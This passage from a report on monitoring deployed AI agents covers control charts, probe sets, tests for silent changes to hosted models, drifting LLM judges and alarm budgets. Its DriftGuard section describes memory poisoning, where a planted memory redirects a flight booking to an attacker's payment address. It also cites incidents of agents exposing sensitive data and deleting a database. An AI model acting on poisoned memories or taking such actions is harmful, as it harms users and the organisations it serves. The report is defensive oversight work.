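runs of each version, where σ is the standard deviation between complete runs of the probe set. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found a median σ of 1.5 percentage points for coding agents. At that level, detecting a 2-point change takes about nine runs of each version, and a 1-point change takes 36. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), which describes that experiment, the researchers ran six configurations ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs. Nine runs therefore mean 4,500 task executions. With a probe set of 50 similar tasks, σ would be about three times as large and the operator would need about 90 runs, so a smaller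 set doesn't reduce the total work.

The number of runs needed also differs between kinds of task. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) calculated how many runs researchers need to compare methods that let an agent improve itself. Detecting a 3.4-point gap takes five runs per method on a set of spreadsheet tasks but 23 on a set of command-line tasks. These runs repeat the whole improvement process, so they vary more than runs of a probe set would, but the difference between the two task sets shows why operators should measure σ on their own probes.

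An operator who monitors continuously can spread the runs over time. One run a day with σ = 1.5 points can feed a CUSUM, which would detect a lasting 2-point change in about a week. Choosing the tasks well also reduces the number of executions needed. If the example agent had a 10% chance of escalating every probe task, detecting a rise to 12% would take about 3,800 executions before the change and 3,800 after it, each set equal to 19 days of the agent's normal work. On tasks that it escalates half the time, the same proportional change in the odds would raise the rate from 50% to 55%, and about 1,500 executions on each side would be enough. Borderline tasks are therefore the most sensitive probes, although a set of only borderline tasks is a poor measure of how the agent usually performs.

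A probe set cannot show how the agent handles new kinds of request, because it contains none. The test conditions may also differ from live use. Anthropic's evaluations, for example, missed faults that affected only some servers or only sessions that had been idle. If an agent keeps the probes in its memory, it may learn the answers, so the operator should run them on a copy of the agent and then discard the copy.

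### Has the hosted model changed?

Many agents depend on a model that another company hosts. The agent's operator sends requests to an endpoint (the address where the provider serves the model) and usually can't see whether the provider has changed the model, the software that runs it or the hardware. Researchers have developed cheap tests that detect such changes by querying the model directly.

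Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply. Some providers also return the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. These fluctuate a little even when nothing has changed, partly because the provider processes each request together with other customers' requests. The method therefore averages each token's log probability over many requests and computes

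S = (1/n) Σ |a_i − b_i|,

where a_i and b_i are the averages for token i in two periods and n is the number of tokens. To judge whether S is larger than chance would produce, the test shuffles the replies between the two periods many times and recalculates S.

On 290 slightly altered versions of five small models, the method separated altered from unaltered models with an area under the curve of 0.92. It could detect a single step of additional training. Running it with one request an hour costs about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. Asking the model 100 algebra questions every hour instead would cost $332 and give an area under the curve of 0.88. The main obstacle is that only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned the log probabilities the method needs.

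The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. All but three were in models with openly published weights, which users might expect to be the most stable. The researchers asked some providers about the earlier changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. No provider has confirmed any of the 37 changes.

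The alarm rule used on these endpoints detects sudden changes better than gradual ones. It compares each 24-hour window with the one before, and triggers only when S is above a fixed minimum and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent mean. A provider that moved traffic to a new version over several weeks might never trigger it, for the same reason that a rolling baseline misses case B. To catch slower changes, an operator could compare the same measurements with those from a fixed reference period.

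In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (February 2026), Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues present a method that works without log probabilities. They look for "border inputs", prompts for which two or more tokens are practically tied as the most likely first token. At temperature zero, most prompts always produce the same first token, but a border input sometimes produces one and sometimes another. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, after which the prompt produces the same first token every time.

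The method finds border inputs by sending short prompts three times each and keeping those that produce different answers. It records 50 answers to each of five such prompts as a reference, then collects three new answers to each at every check. Three answers to one prompt are weak evidence, because if two tokens are equally likely, all three answers agree by chance a quarter of the time. The three answers agree for each of the five prompts by chance only (1/4)⁵ of the time, or about once in 1,000 checks.

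In tests on altered models, the border-input method reached an area under the curve of 0.90 at $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best competing method that uses only text output cost $67 and reached 0.88. The researchers found at least one border input on 78% of 131 endpoints. They also checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and identified eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog directly corroborates one of them, in which requests for one Mistral model were redirected to a different one.

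In March 2026, a third group published a method that compares behaviour more broadly. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, send 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts and convert the answers to embeddings. For each prompt, they compare the new answers X with the reference answers Y using the energy distance,

2E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖,

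where E denotes an average, and X′ and Y′ are further answers from the same two groups. The distance is zero if both groups have the same distribution. The system adds the distances over all prompts, tests the sum by shuffling, and uses e-values to accumulate evidence since the last reference fingerprint. This gives it a better chance of finding weak but lasting changes than a comparison of adjacent days.

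In controlled tests with hourly fingerprints, the system detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and less precise weights at the next check. It needed 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. In use, it flagged a change at the provider Parasail in December 2025, and Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

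| | Log probabilities | Border inputs | Behavioural fingerprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per check | 1 | 15 | 800 |
| Yearly cost of hourly checks | $0.14 | $2.20 | Not reported |
| Area under the curve for small changes | 0.92 | 0.90 | Not reported |
| Suspected changes in use | 37 on 189 endpoints | 8 on 53 endpoints | No total reported |
| Confirmed changes | None | One, by a changelog | One, by the provider |

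The two areas under the curve come from different sets of models, so the small gap between them means little. None of the studies can measure a false-alarm rate for real endpoints, because nobody outside the providers knows when the models changed.

Even a confirmed change in the model would not prove that it caused a rise in escalations. These tests can also detect hardware or software changes that hardly affect the agent's decisions. A change that coincides with the rise is useful evidence only if changes are rare. The log-probability study found 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year, so an average endpoint has about a 9% chance of one in any 42-day period. A model change during case B would therefore be a useful lead on an average endpoint, but almost meaningless on an unstable one. Leshin and colleagues found that one provider's version of the model Kimi K2 triggered an alarm at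 nearly every check in November 2025, whereas the version hosted by the model's developer triggered none.

### Has the judge changed?

The example agent's logs record each escalation, so its escalation rate does not depend on anyone's judgment. Metrics such as answer quality often come from a language model judge, and a change in the judge can look like a change in the agent.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested the effect of upgrading the judge by having old and new versions of three models score the same research proposals. The new version of Qwen was about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient. The new version of Gemma was stricter on weak proposals but more lenient on strong ones. The new version of Mistral Small gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments about each.

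These failures need different remedies. If all scores have moved by a similar amount, the operator can subtract the difference from the new judge's scores. This wouldn't work for Gemma, because a correction that fits average work would be wrong for an agent whose work is getting worse. In that case, the operator should keep the old judge or have the new one rescore the old work. A judge that gives nearly everything the same score is useless for monitoring, and correcting its scores can't help because they barely distinguish good work from bad.

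Zhang and Yang propose that operators run a check of about 200 calls on a small set of reference items before adopting a new judge. They set the thresholds after seeing some of their data, then tested them on two further pairs of models. For the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the check correctly indicated a general shift towards strictness but understated its size. The two versions disagreed about which side of the cutoff an item fell on for 12.5% of the reference items and 33% of a larger collection. Calibration reduced the disagreement on the larger collection to 19%.

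Pinning the judge, which means always requesting the same dated version, keeps deliberate upgrades from affecting the metric. Zhang and Yang note that a pinned version does not guarantee unchanged weights, so the provider could still change the judge without announcing it. An operator who runs an open-weight judge on their own machines can keep it unchanged for as long as they like.

When a judge has to be replaced, re-scoring old runs with the new judge makes their scores comparable with later ones. Suppose the old judge passed 90% of last month's runs and the new one passes 87% of this month's. If the new judge also passes only 87% of last month's runs, the drop came from the change of judge. Operators can only make this check if they stored the full runs as well as the scores.

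*Who Drifted* automates a similar comparison. It regularly has the current judge score a fixed set of human-scored answers and monitors the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores. A decline in the agent cannot affect these old answers, so a change in the gap must come from the judge. If the gap triggers an alarm before the agent's own scores do, or within a set number of items afterwards, the system attributes the drift to the judge.

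This works only if the system re-scores enough old answers. When the judge moved to a slightly more lenient version, the system detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs with 50 reference answers, but in nearly all of them with 200 answers re-scored four times as often. Too few checks can also produce the wrong diagnosis. With the smaller set, the system wrongly attributed a large artificial shift in the judge to the agent in 48 of 60 runs. With the larger set and a generous waiting period, it correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs after a real change to a stricter scoring prompt. In half of those runs, the agent had declined too. The system reports only the judge in such cases, so the operator has to check the agent again after repairing the judge.

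A judge that hasn't changed can also lose agreement with people because the cases it scores have changed. *PromptOps* (2026) calls this "judge drift". A fixed set of old answers can't reveal it, so the operator needs fresh human scores as well. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a system in which people re-score about 300 recent items every week, with extra weight on newer products. The judge passes if its agreement with the majority is no more than two standard deviations below that of the average human rater. This standard becomes easy to meet when the raters disagree widely, so the operator should track their agreement with each other too.

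### Tracing a change to particular memories

If the model, the tools and the judge are unchanged, an agent's memory may explain the change, but it is hard to find out which memory is responsible. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that retrieves several memories before booking a flight. One of them looks suspicious but is harmless, while another that looks routine contains an attacker's payment address. Only neutralising the memory with the address makes the agent's behaviour safe.

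DriftGuard learns from experiments of this kind. It rewinds a recorded run to just before an action and continues it twice, once with the original memory and once after a language model has removed any suspected harmful instructions from that memory. It repeats the comparison three times and records the majority result for whether the agent's next action changed, whether an attack or rule violation disappeared, and whether a task that had failed now succeeded.

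Replaying every run for every memory would be too slow in live use, about 20 times slower than DriftGuard's own check. DriftGuard therefore uses a small language model trained to predict the replay results from the information available before each action. DriftGuard then rewrites any memory whose predicted risk is too high.

In tests with an agent built on GPT-5.6 Luna, DriftGuard found 55% to 73% of the harmful memories when the researchers let it flag 10% of the harmless ones. Claude Opus 5, given examples of the task, found 40% to 56%. Harmful memories were rare, making up about 4% of the hardest test set, so at that setting only about one in five memories flagged there would be harmful. Rewriting a memory is a mild response to a false alarm. In a separate test, DriftGuard cut one type of attack's success rate from 77% to 3%, and the agent completed more of its ordinary tasks. DriftGuard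 added 1.5 seconds per task.

Pan and colleagues use "memory drift" to mean the effect of a poisoned or misleading memory, which can change an agent's behaviour in a single step. Their method is less suited to case B because it neutralises one memory at a time. If 50 memories each raised the escalation rate by 0.04 points, they would together produce the full rise of 2 points, but removing any one would have no visible effect. The researchers acknowledge that their method does not capture interactions between memories.

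For slow changes, an operator can compare whole copies of the memory instead. If the operator saves a copy every week, they can run the same agent on the probe set with the copy from before the drift and then with the current one. A clear difference would suggest that the memory as a whole caused the drift, and testing the copies in between would show when the memory changed. If the change built up evenly, no single week would stand out, and the operator would have to correct or restore the whole memory.

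## How can one system watch for both?

To catch case A on the day it happens and case B within weeks, an operator needs both a Shewhart chart and a CUSUM or EWMA chart on the same metric. The simplest way to combine them is to give both charts the same readings and respond when either raises an alarm.

The idea is well established in quality control. *A Combined npx-X Control Chart to Monitor the Process Mean* (Sampaio, Ho and de Medeiros, 2013) traces it to a 1977 clinical chemistry paper by Westgard and colleagues and mentions a later use in groundwater monitoring.

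### What a second chart costs

Adding a chart increases the number of false alarms. Abeygunawardana (2007), in *Design and Analysis of Simultaneous Control Charting Schemes*, simulated a CUSUM and a Shewhart chart that each averaged 1,000 readings between false alarms. Run together, they averaged 510. Adding a second CUSUM reduced the average to about 384. Beyond five charts, the average hardly changed, presumably because further CUSUMs mostly raise false alarms at the same times as the existing ones.

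Wider limits can restore the original false-alarm rate, at the price of slower detection. Abeygunawardana measured that price by setting every scheme to an average of 370 readings between false alarms. The table gives the average number of readings before an alarm when a lasting shift begins after the charts have been running for a while:

| Lasting shift | Shewhart alone | CUSUM alone, k = 0.5 | Both | Shewhart and four CUSUMs |
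|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 156 | 33.8 | 39.1 | 29.5 |
| 1σ | 44.0 | 9.21 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| 2σ | 6.32 | 3.54 | 3.58 | 3.43 |
| 4σ | 1.19 | 1.80 | 1.24 | 1.25 |

The two-chart scheme uses limits of 3.19σ for single readings and h = 5.4 for the CUSUM. It takes one reading longer than the CUSUM alone to detect a 1σ shift, and it detects a 4σ shift almost as fast as the Shewhart chart. For the example agent, the reading in case A is 3.5σ above the baseline, so the scheme still raises an alarm the same day. In case B without noise, the alarm comes on day 43 instead of day 42.

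The table understates the value of the Shewhart chart for one-day faults, because its figures apply only to shifts that last. A CUSUM that misses a lasting 4σ shift on the first day will probably catch it on the second, but the fault in case A lasts only one day. Abeygunawardana gives an example with 56 readings, the last of them raised by 3σ. The Shewhart chart and a scheme that included a Shewhart chart signalled immediately, while a CUSUM alone did not.

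Three more CUSUMs, with allowances of 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0, widen the range of shifts that the scheme detects quickly. In case B, they would bring the noise-free alarm forward by three days, to day 40. That is a small gain for three more charts per metric, so most operators can start with two charts. Combinations of EWMA charts performed similarly in the same study.

Running charts side by side works better than feeding one into another. *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* examines a design that feeds an EWMA into a CUSUM. For shifts present from the first reading, this design detected very small ones slightly faster than a plain CUSUM, but was substantially slower for medium and large ones. When the shift began later, the plain CUSUM was at least as good for shifts of every size.

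An operator also shouldn't wait for both charts to agree, because the CUSUM misses case A and the Shewhart chart usually misses case B. Requiring agreement is useful when the second test uses new and more expensive data. Sampaio and colleagues designed such a scheme for factories. An inspector first sorts part of a sample with a simple pass-or-fail gauge and takes exact measurements of the rest only if too many items fail. The process stops only if both tests signal. In one configuration, the scheme took 29% less time on average to detect a 1σ shift than a chart of exact measurements alone. An agent's operator could similarly count escalations every day and pay people to grade a sample of runs only after an alarm.

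### An alarm budget

A chart with three-σ limits and one reading a day raises a false alarm about once a year, but an organisation may have hundreds of charts. The false-alarm budget below is our own calculation from the charts' nominal error rates, not a published result. It assumes 50 agents with 10 metrics each, one reading per metric per day, and normally distributed noise.

With limits on both sides and the usual false-alarm rate of 0.27%, the 500 Shewhart charts raise

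500 × 0.0027 = 1.35

false alarms a day. If each metric also has a CUSUM with an average run length of 465, the CUSUMs add 500/465 ≈ 1.1 a day. The total is about 17 a week, and if each takes an hour to dismiss, somebody spends two working days a week on agents that haven't changed. Correlated metrics do not alter this average, but they make the false alarms arrive in clusters.

Abeygunawardana's two-chart scheme reduces the total to 500/370 ≈ 1.35 false alarms a day, the same as for the Shewhart charts alone. Settings copied from a software manual may produce many more. The worked example in SAS's *XCHART Statement* combines the two charts with an average of 111 readings between false alarms, which would mean 4.5 a day across 500 metrics.

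Suppose the operator will accept one false alarm a week from the Shewhart charts and one from the CUSUMs. Each chart may then raise one every 3,500 readings. The Shewhart limits have to widen to 3.63σ, and h has to rise from 5 to about 7. The two charts pay very different prices for this:

| | Usual limits | One false alarm a week from each type |
|---|---|---|
| Shewhart: upper limit for the example agent | 16.4% | 17.7% |
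| Shewhart: chance of catching one day at 20% | 91% | 78% |
| Shewhart: chance of catching one day at 15% | 30% | 14% |
| Shewhart: average delay for a lasting 1σ shift | 44 days | 234 days |
| CUSUM: average delay for a lasting 1σ shift | 10 days | 14 days |
| CUSUM: noise-free alarm in case B | day 42 | day 46 |

Case A, at 17.5%, no longer raises an alarm. The CUSUM raises its alarm only four days later, because its false alarms become rarer very quickly as h rises, while its delay grows only in proportion to h. An operator with too many alarms can therefore raise h considerably without adding much delay, but would do better to find other ways to reduce false alarms from single readings.

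Real false-alarm rates can be well above the rates a chart was designed for. In an example from *A nonparametric control chart based on the Mann-Whitney statistic* (2008), a 10% rise in the variance of the noise, or only 5% in its standard deviation, cut the average time between false alarms from 500 readings to 215 on an EWMA chart designed to detect small shifts. With 500 such charts, each taking one reading a day, false alarms would rise from 1 to 2.3 a day. Before switching the system on, an operator should replay several months of past readings through it and count the alarms.

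An average can also be the wrong target for a new system, because people may learn to ignore the system after a burst of early false alarms. *New Results for Two-Sided CUSUM-Shewhart Control Charts* describes an alternative that Yashchin proposed in 1985, which fixes the probability of getting through the first K readings without a false alarm. A Shewhart chart needs limits of about 3.25σ to have a 90% chance of going 90 days without a false alarm on one metric.

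### Fewer charts, joint statistics and false discoveries

The easiest remedy is to drop metrics. If the operator keeps three metrics per agent, limits of 3.3σ, or 17.0% for the example agent, are enough to hold false alarms to one a week across 150 Shewhart charts, and case A raises an alarm again. Good candidates for removal are metrics that nearly duplicate others, such as token count when step count is already monitored, and metrics whose alarms nobody would act on.

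Combining an agent's metrics into one statistic also reduces the number of charts. Adding up squared deviations works for independent metrics, and Hotelling's T², named after the statistician Harold Hotelling, extends this to correlated ones:

T² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where x is the list of today's readings, μ the list of baseline means, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much each metric varies and how each pair varies together. Suppose step count and token count have a correlation of 0.8. If both are 2σ above their means, T² is 4.4, well below the three-σ equivalent of 11.8, because long runs normally use more tokens. If steps are 2σ high and tokens 2σ low, T² is 40. Neither metric would trigger its own chart, but the combination is very unusual and might mean that the agent is repeating short, failed calls.

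With one T² chart per agent, the 50 agents together produce only 0.135 false alarms a day, about one a week, without widening the limits. Like the sum of squares, T² is weak when only one metric changes. With ten independent metrics, the limit is about 27. A reading like case A contributes 12.5 and the other nine metrics add about 9, so the alarm goes off only about 11% of the time. The operator also has to estimate 55 variances and covariances from baseline data, and an alarm does not identify which metric changed.

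Daily T² uses only that day's readings. A multivariate EWMA chart smooths each metric, then computes T² from the smoothed values, using their smaller covariance. At the end of case B, with the other nine metrics unchanged, the daily T² averages 10.9, hardly above its normal value of 10. With λ = 0.1, the smoothed version averages 26.9, right at the limit, so noise should push it over the limit within a few weeks. A reasonable setup is one multivariate EWMA chart per agent, plus separate charts for the two or three most important metrics.

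A third approach keeps all 500 charts and makes the threshold depend on how many of them look unusual. Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure of 1995 controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. Each reading gets a p-value, the probability of a reading at least that extreme if nothing has changed. The operator sorts the 500 p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest i for which

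p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ i × q/500,

and flags the first i metrics. With q = 0.1, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.0002 to count by itself. Case A has a p-value of about 0.0004, so it would normally pass unnoticed if it were the only change. But if a shared tool failed and 20 agents had readings like case A on the same day, the threshold for the twentieth would be 0.004 and the procedure would flag all of them.

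This makes the procedure better at finding faults that several agents share than faults in one agent. On a day when nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 10% if the metrics are independent. The guarantee covers each day's list separately. It suits single readings better than CUSUM totals, because a total that is high by chance today will probably still be high tomorrow.

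### Matching the response to the change

Alarms need a planned response. In Rao and colleagues' workshops, one participant said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". The plan should depend on how fast the harm accumulates and whether anyone can undo it.

The system should automatically block a sudden dangerous action or stop the run. When it detects drift, it is usually better to leave the agent running, postpone other updates so that they don't affect the comparison, and test the current version against an earlier one. At the end of case B, for example, the agent still completes 176 tasks a day, and switching it off would hand all 176 to people in order to spare them four. But if the drift is in a safety metric, such as when an agent has slowly begun to comply with more harmful requests, the operator may have to restrict its tools while the investigation continues.

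The harm done per day also determines how long a detector may take. If a change causes a constant daily loss c and the operator can tolerate a total loss L, the operator has L/c days to detect, investigate and repair the problem. For example, if a fault makes an agent pay out $400 a day in mistaken refunds and the operator can accept a loss of $2,000, the operator has five days. If the daily loss instead starts near zero and rises by s each day, the total loss grows with the square of the time, and the operator has about √(2L/s) days.

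In case B, s is 0.1 escalations. An operator who can tolerate 100 extra escalations has until day 44, so the CUSUM's alarm on day 42 leaves two days for the investigation. An operator who can tolerate only 50 has until day 31. A CUSUM with k = 0.25 and h = 8 raises its alarm on day 37, which is too late. Lowering h to 5 moves the alarm to day 31, which leaves no time for a repair, and false alarms come about every 70 days instead of every 370. If neither setting is acceptable, the operator needs more evidence per day, for example from a nightly probe set.

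Sometimes a problem needs a response before the next reading. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) mentions an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it. A daily chart could not have caught this in time, but an alert on each run might have. When the harm is immediate, as with the deleted database at PocketOS or the simulated robots that fell before any alarm, only a check before the action or a safer design can prevent it.

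The table sets out one possible arrangement. The times for cases A and B come from the calculations above, and the others are rough.

| Change | Metric | Comparison | Detector | Time to alarm | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous action | Type of tool call | List of irreversible actions | Check before execution | Before the action | Block it and ask a person |
| Strange run | Steps, tool calls, errors | Ordinary runs | Outlier score, then a language model | Seconds to minutes | Stop the run and read it |
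| One bad day (case A) | Escalation rate | Fixed baseline for that weekday | Shewhart chart | Same day | Look for outages and recent releases |
| Slow drift (case B) | Escalation rate, adjusted for task mix | Fixed baseline | CUSUM or EWMA | About six weeks | Keep running, compare versions on a probe set |
| Small shifts in many metrics | All main metrics together | Fixed means and covariances | Multivariate EWMA | Days to weeks | Find which metrics moved, then treat as drift |
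| New version of a hosted model | Answers to fixed prompts | Stored reference answers | Endpoint test | Hours to days | Re-run the probe set, recalibrate detectors |

### What organisations do in 2026

Many organisations have not yet decided what counts as normal, which is the first step. Abnormal AI, which sells behavioural security software, surveyed 525 security professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees. According to IT Brew, 43.6% had difficulty defining a baseline of normal agent behaviour, although 87% said their organisation had mostly or fully put behavioural baselining into operation. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* reports that, in the same survey, nearly half of the respondents called their organisation "not at all effective" at establishing and maintaining agent baselines, while about two in five called it very or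 extremely effective. About half had baselines for AI agents, compared with 76% for user sign-ins.

This survey comes from a vendor whose products address the problem, and the answers are self-assessments. It also concerns security, so it provides little evidence of how many firms chart escalation rates or task success. Still, the split between the two large groups suggests that practice varies widely even among big companies. Respondents most often named false positives and the difficulty of defining normal activity as obstacles to wider baselining. Just over half said that their organisation typically needed at least four hours from detecting an anomaly of any kind to completing the investigation and repair, and that time has to fit within the tolerable delay.

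Cost is another obstacle. In Srikumar and Nguyen's example, a bank's agents check new clients' identities and credit histories. Storing every model call, reasoning step and tool call would be impractically expensive, and the records are scattered among companies that don't share them. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend monitoring high-risk agents more heavily and keeping less detail for the rest. They also point to Anthropic's filters for policy violations, which once added 23% to computing costs. Anthropic cut that to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a costly one only on flagged traffic.

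Sampling saves money, but sampling outcomes can make a drift chart much less sensitive. If the example agent's operator recorded the outcome of only one task in ten, σ would rise to 6.7 percentage points and the final shift in case B would shrink from 0.94σ to 0.3σ. Outcomes take up almost no space, so the operator can record all of them and save money by keeping fewer full transcripts. The operator still needs transcripts from a small random sample of runs as well as the flagged ones, because after a drift alarm somebody has to compare ordinary runs from before and after the change.

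Standards bodies have so far offered general direction. Rao and colleagues list baselines, alarm thresholds and how often to monitor among the unsettled questions, and their workshop participants repeatedly asked for standards that do not yet exist. Slides from an April 2026 NIST webinar describe a new AI Agent Standards Initiative. The law firm Pillsbury reports that NIST also planned listening sessions with the finance, health care and education sectors to inform possible guidance on agents in production.

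Singapore acted earlier, launching its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Computer Weekly reports that the framework recommends baseline testing and continuous monitoring throughout an agent's life. IMDA, the government agency that developed it, accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale, which leaves most monitoring to automatic detectors. *CISA, Partners Offer Agentic AI Adoption Guidance* reports that cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom have also issued joint advice on adopting agents carefully.
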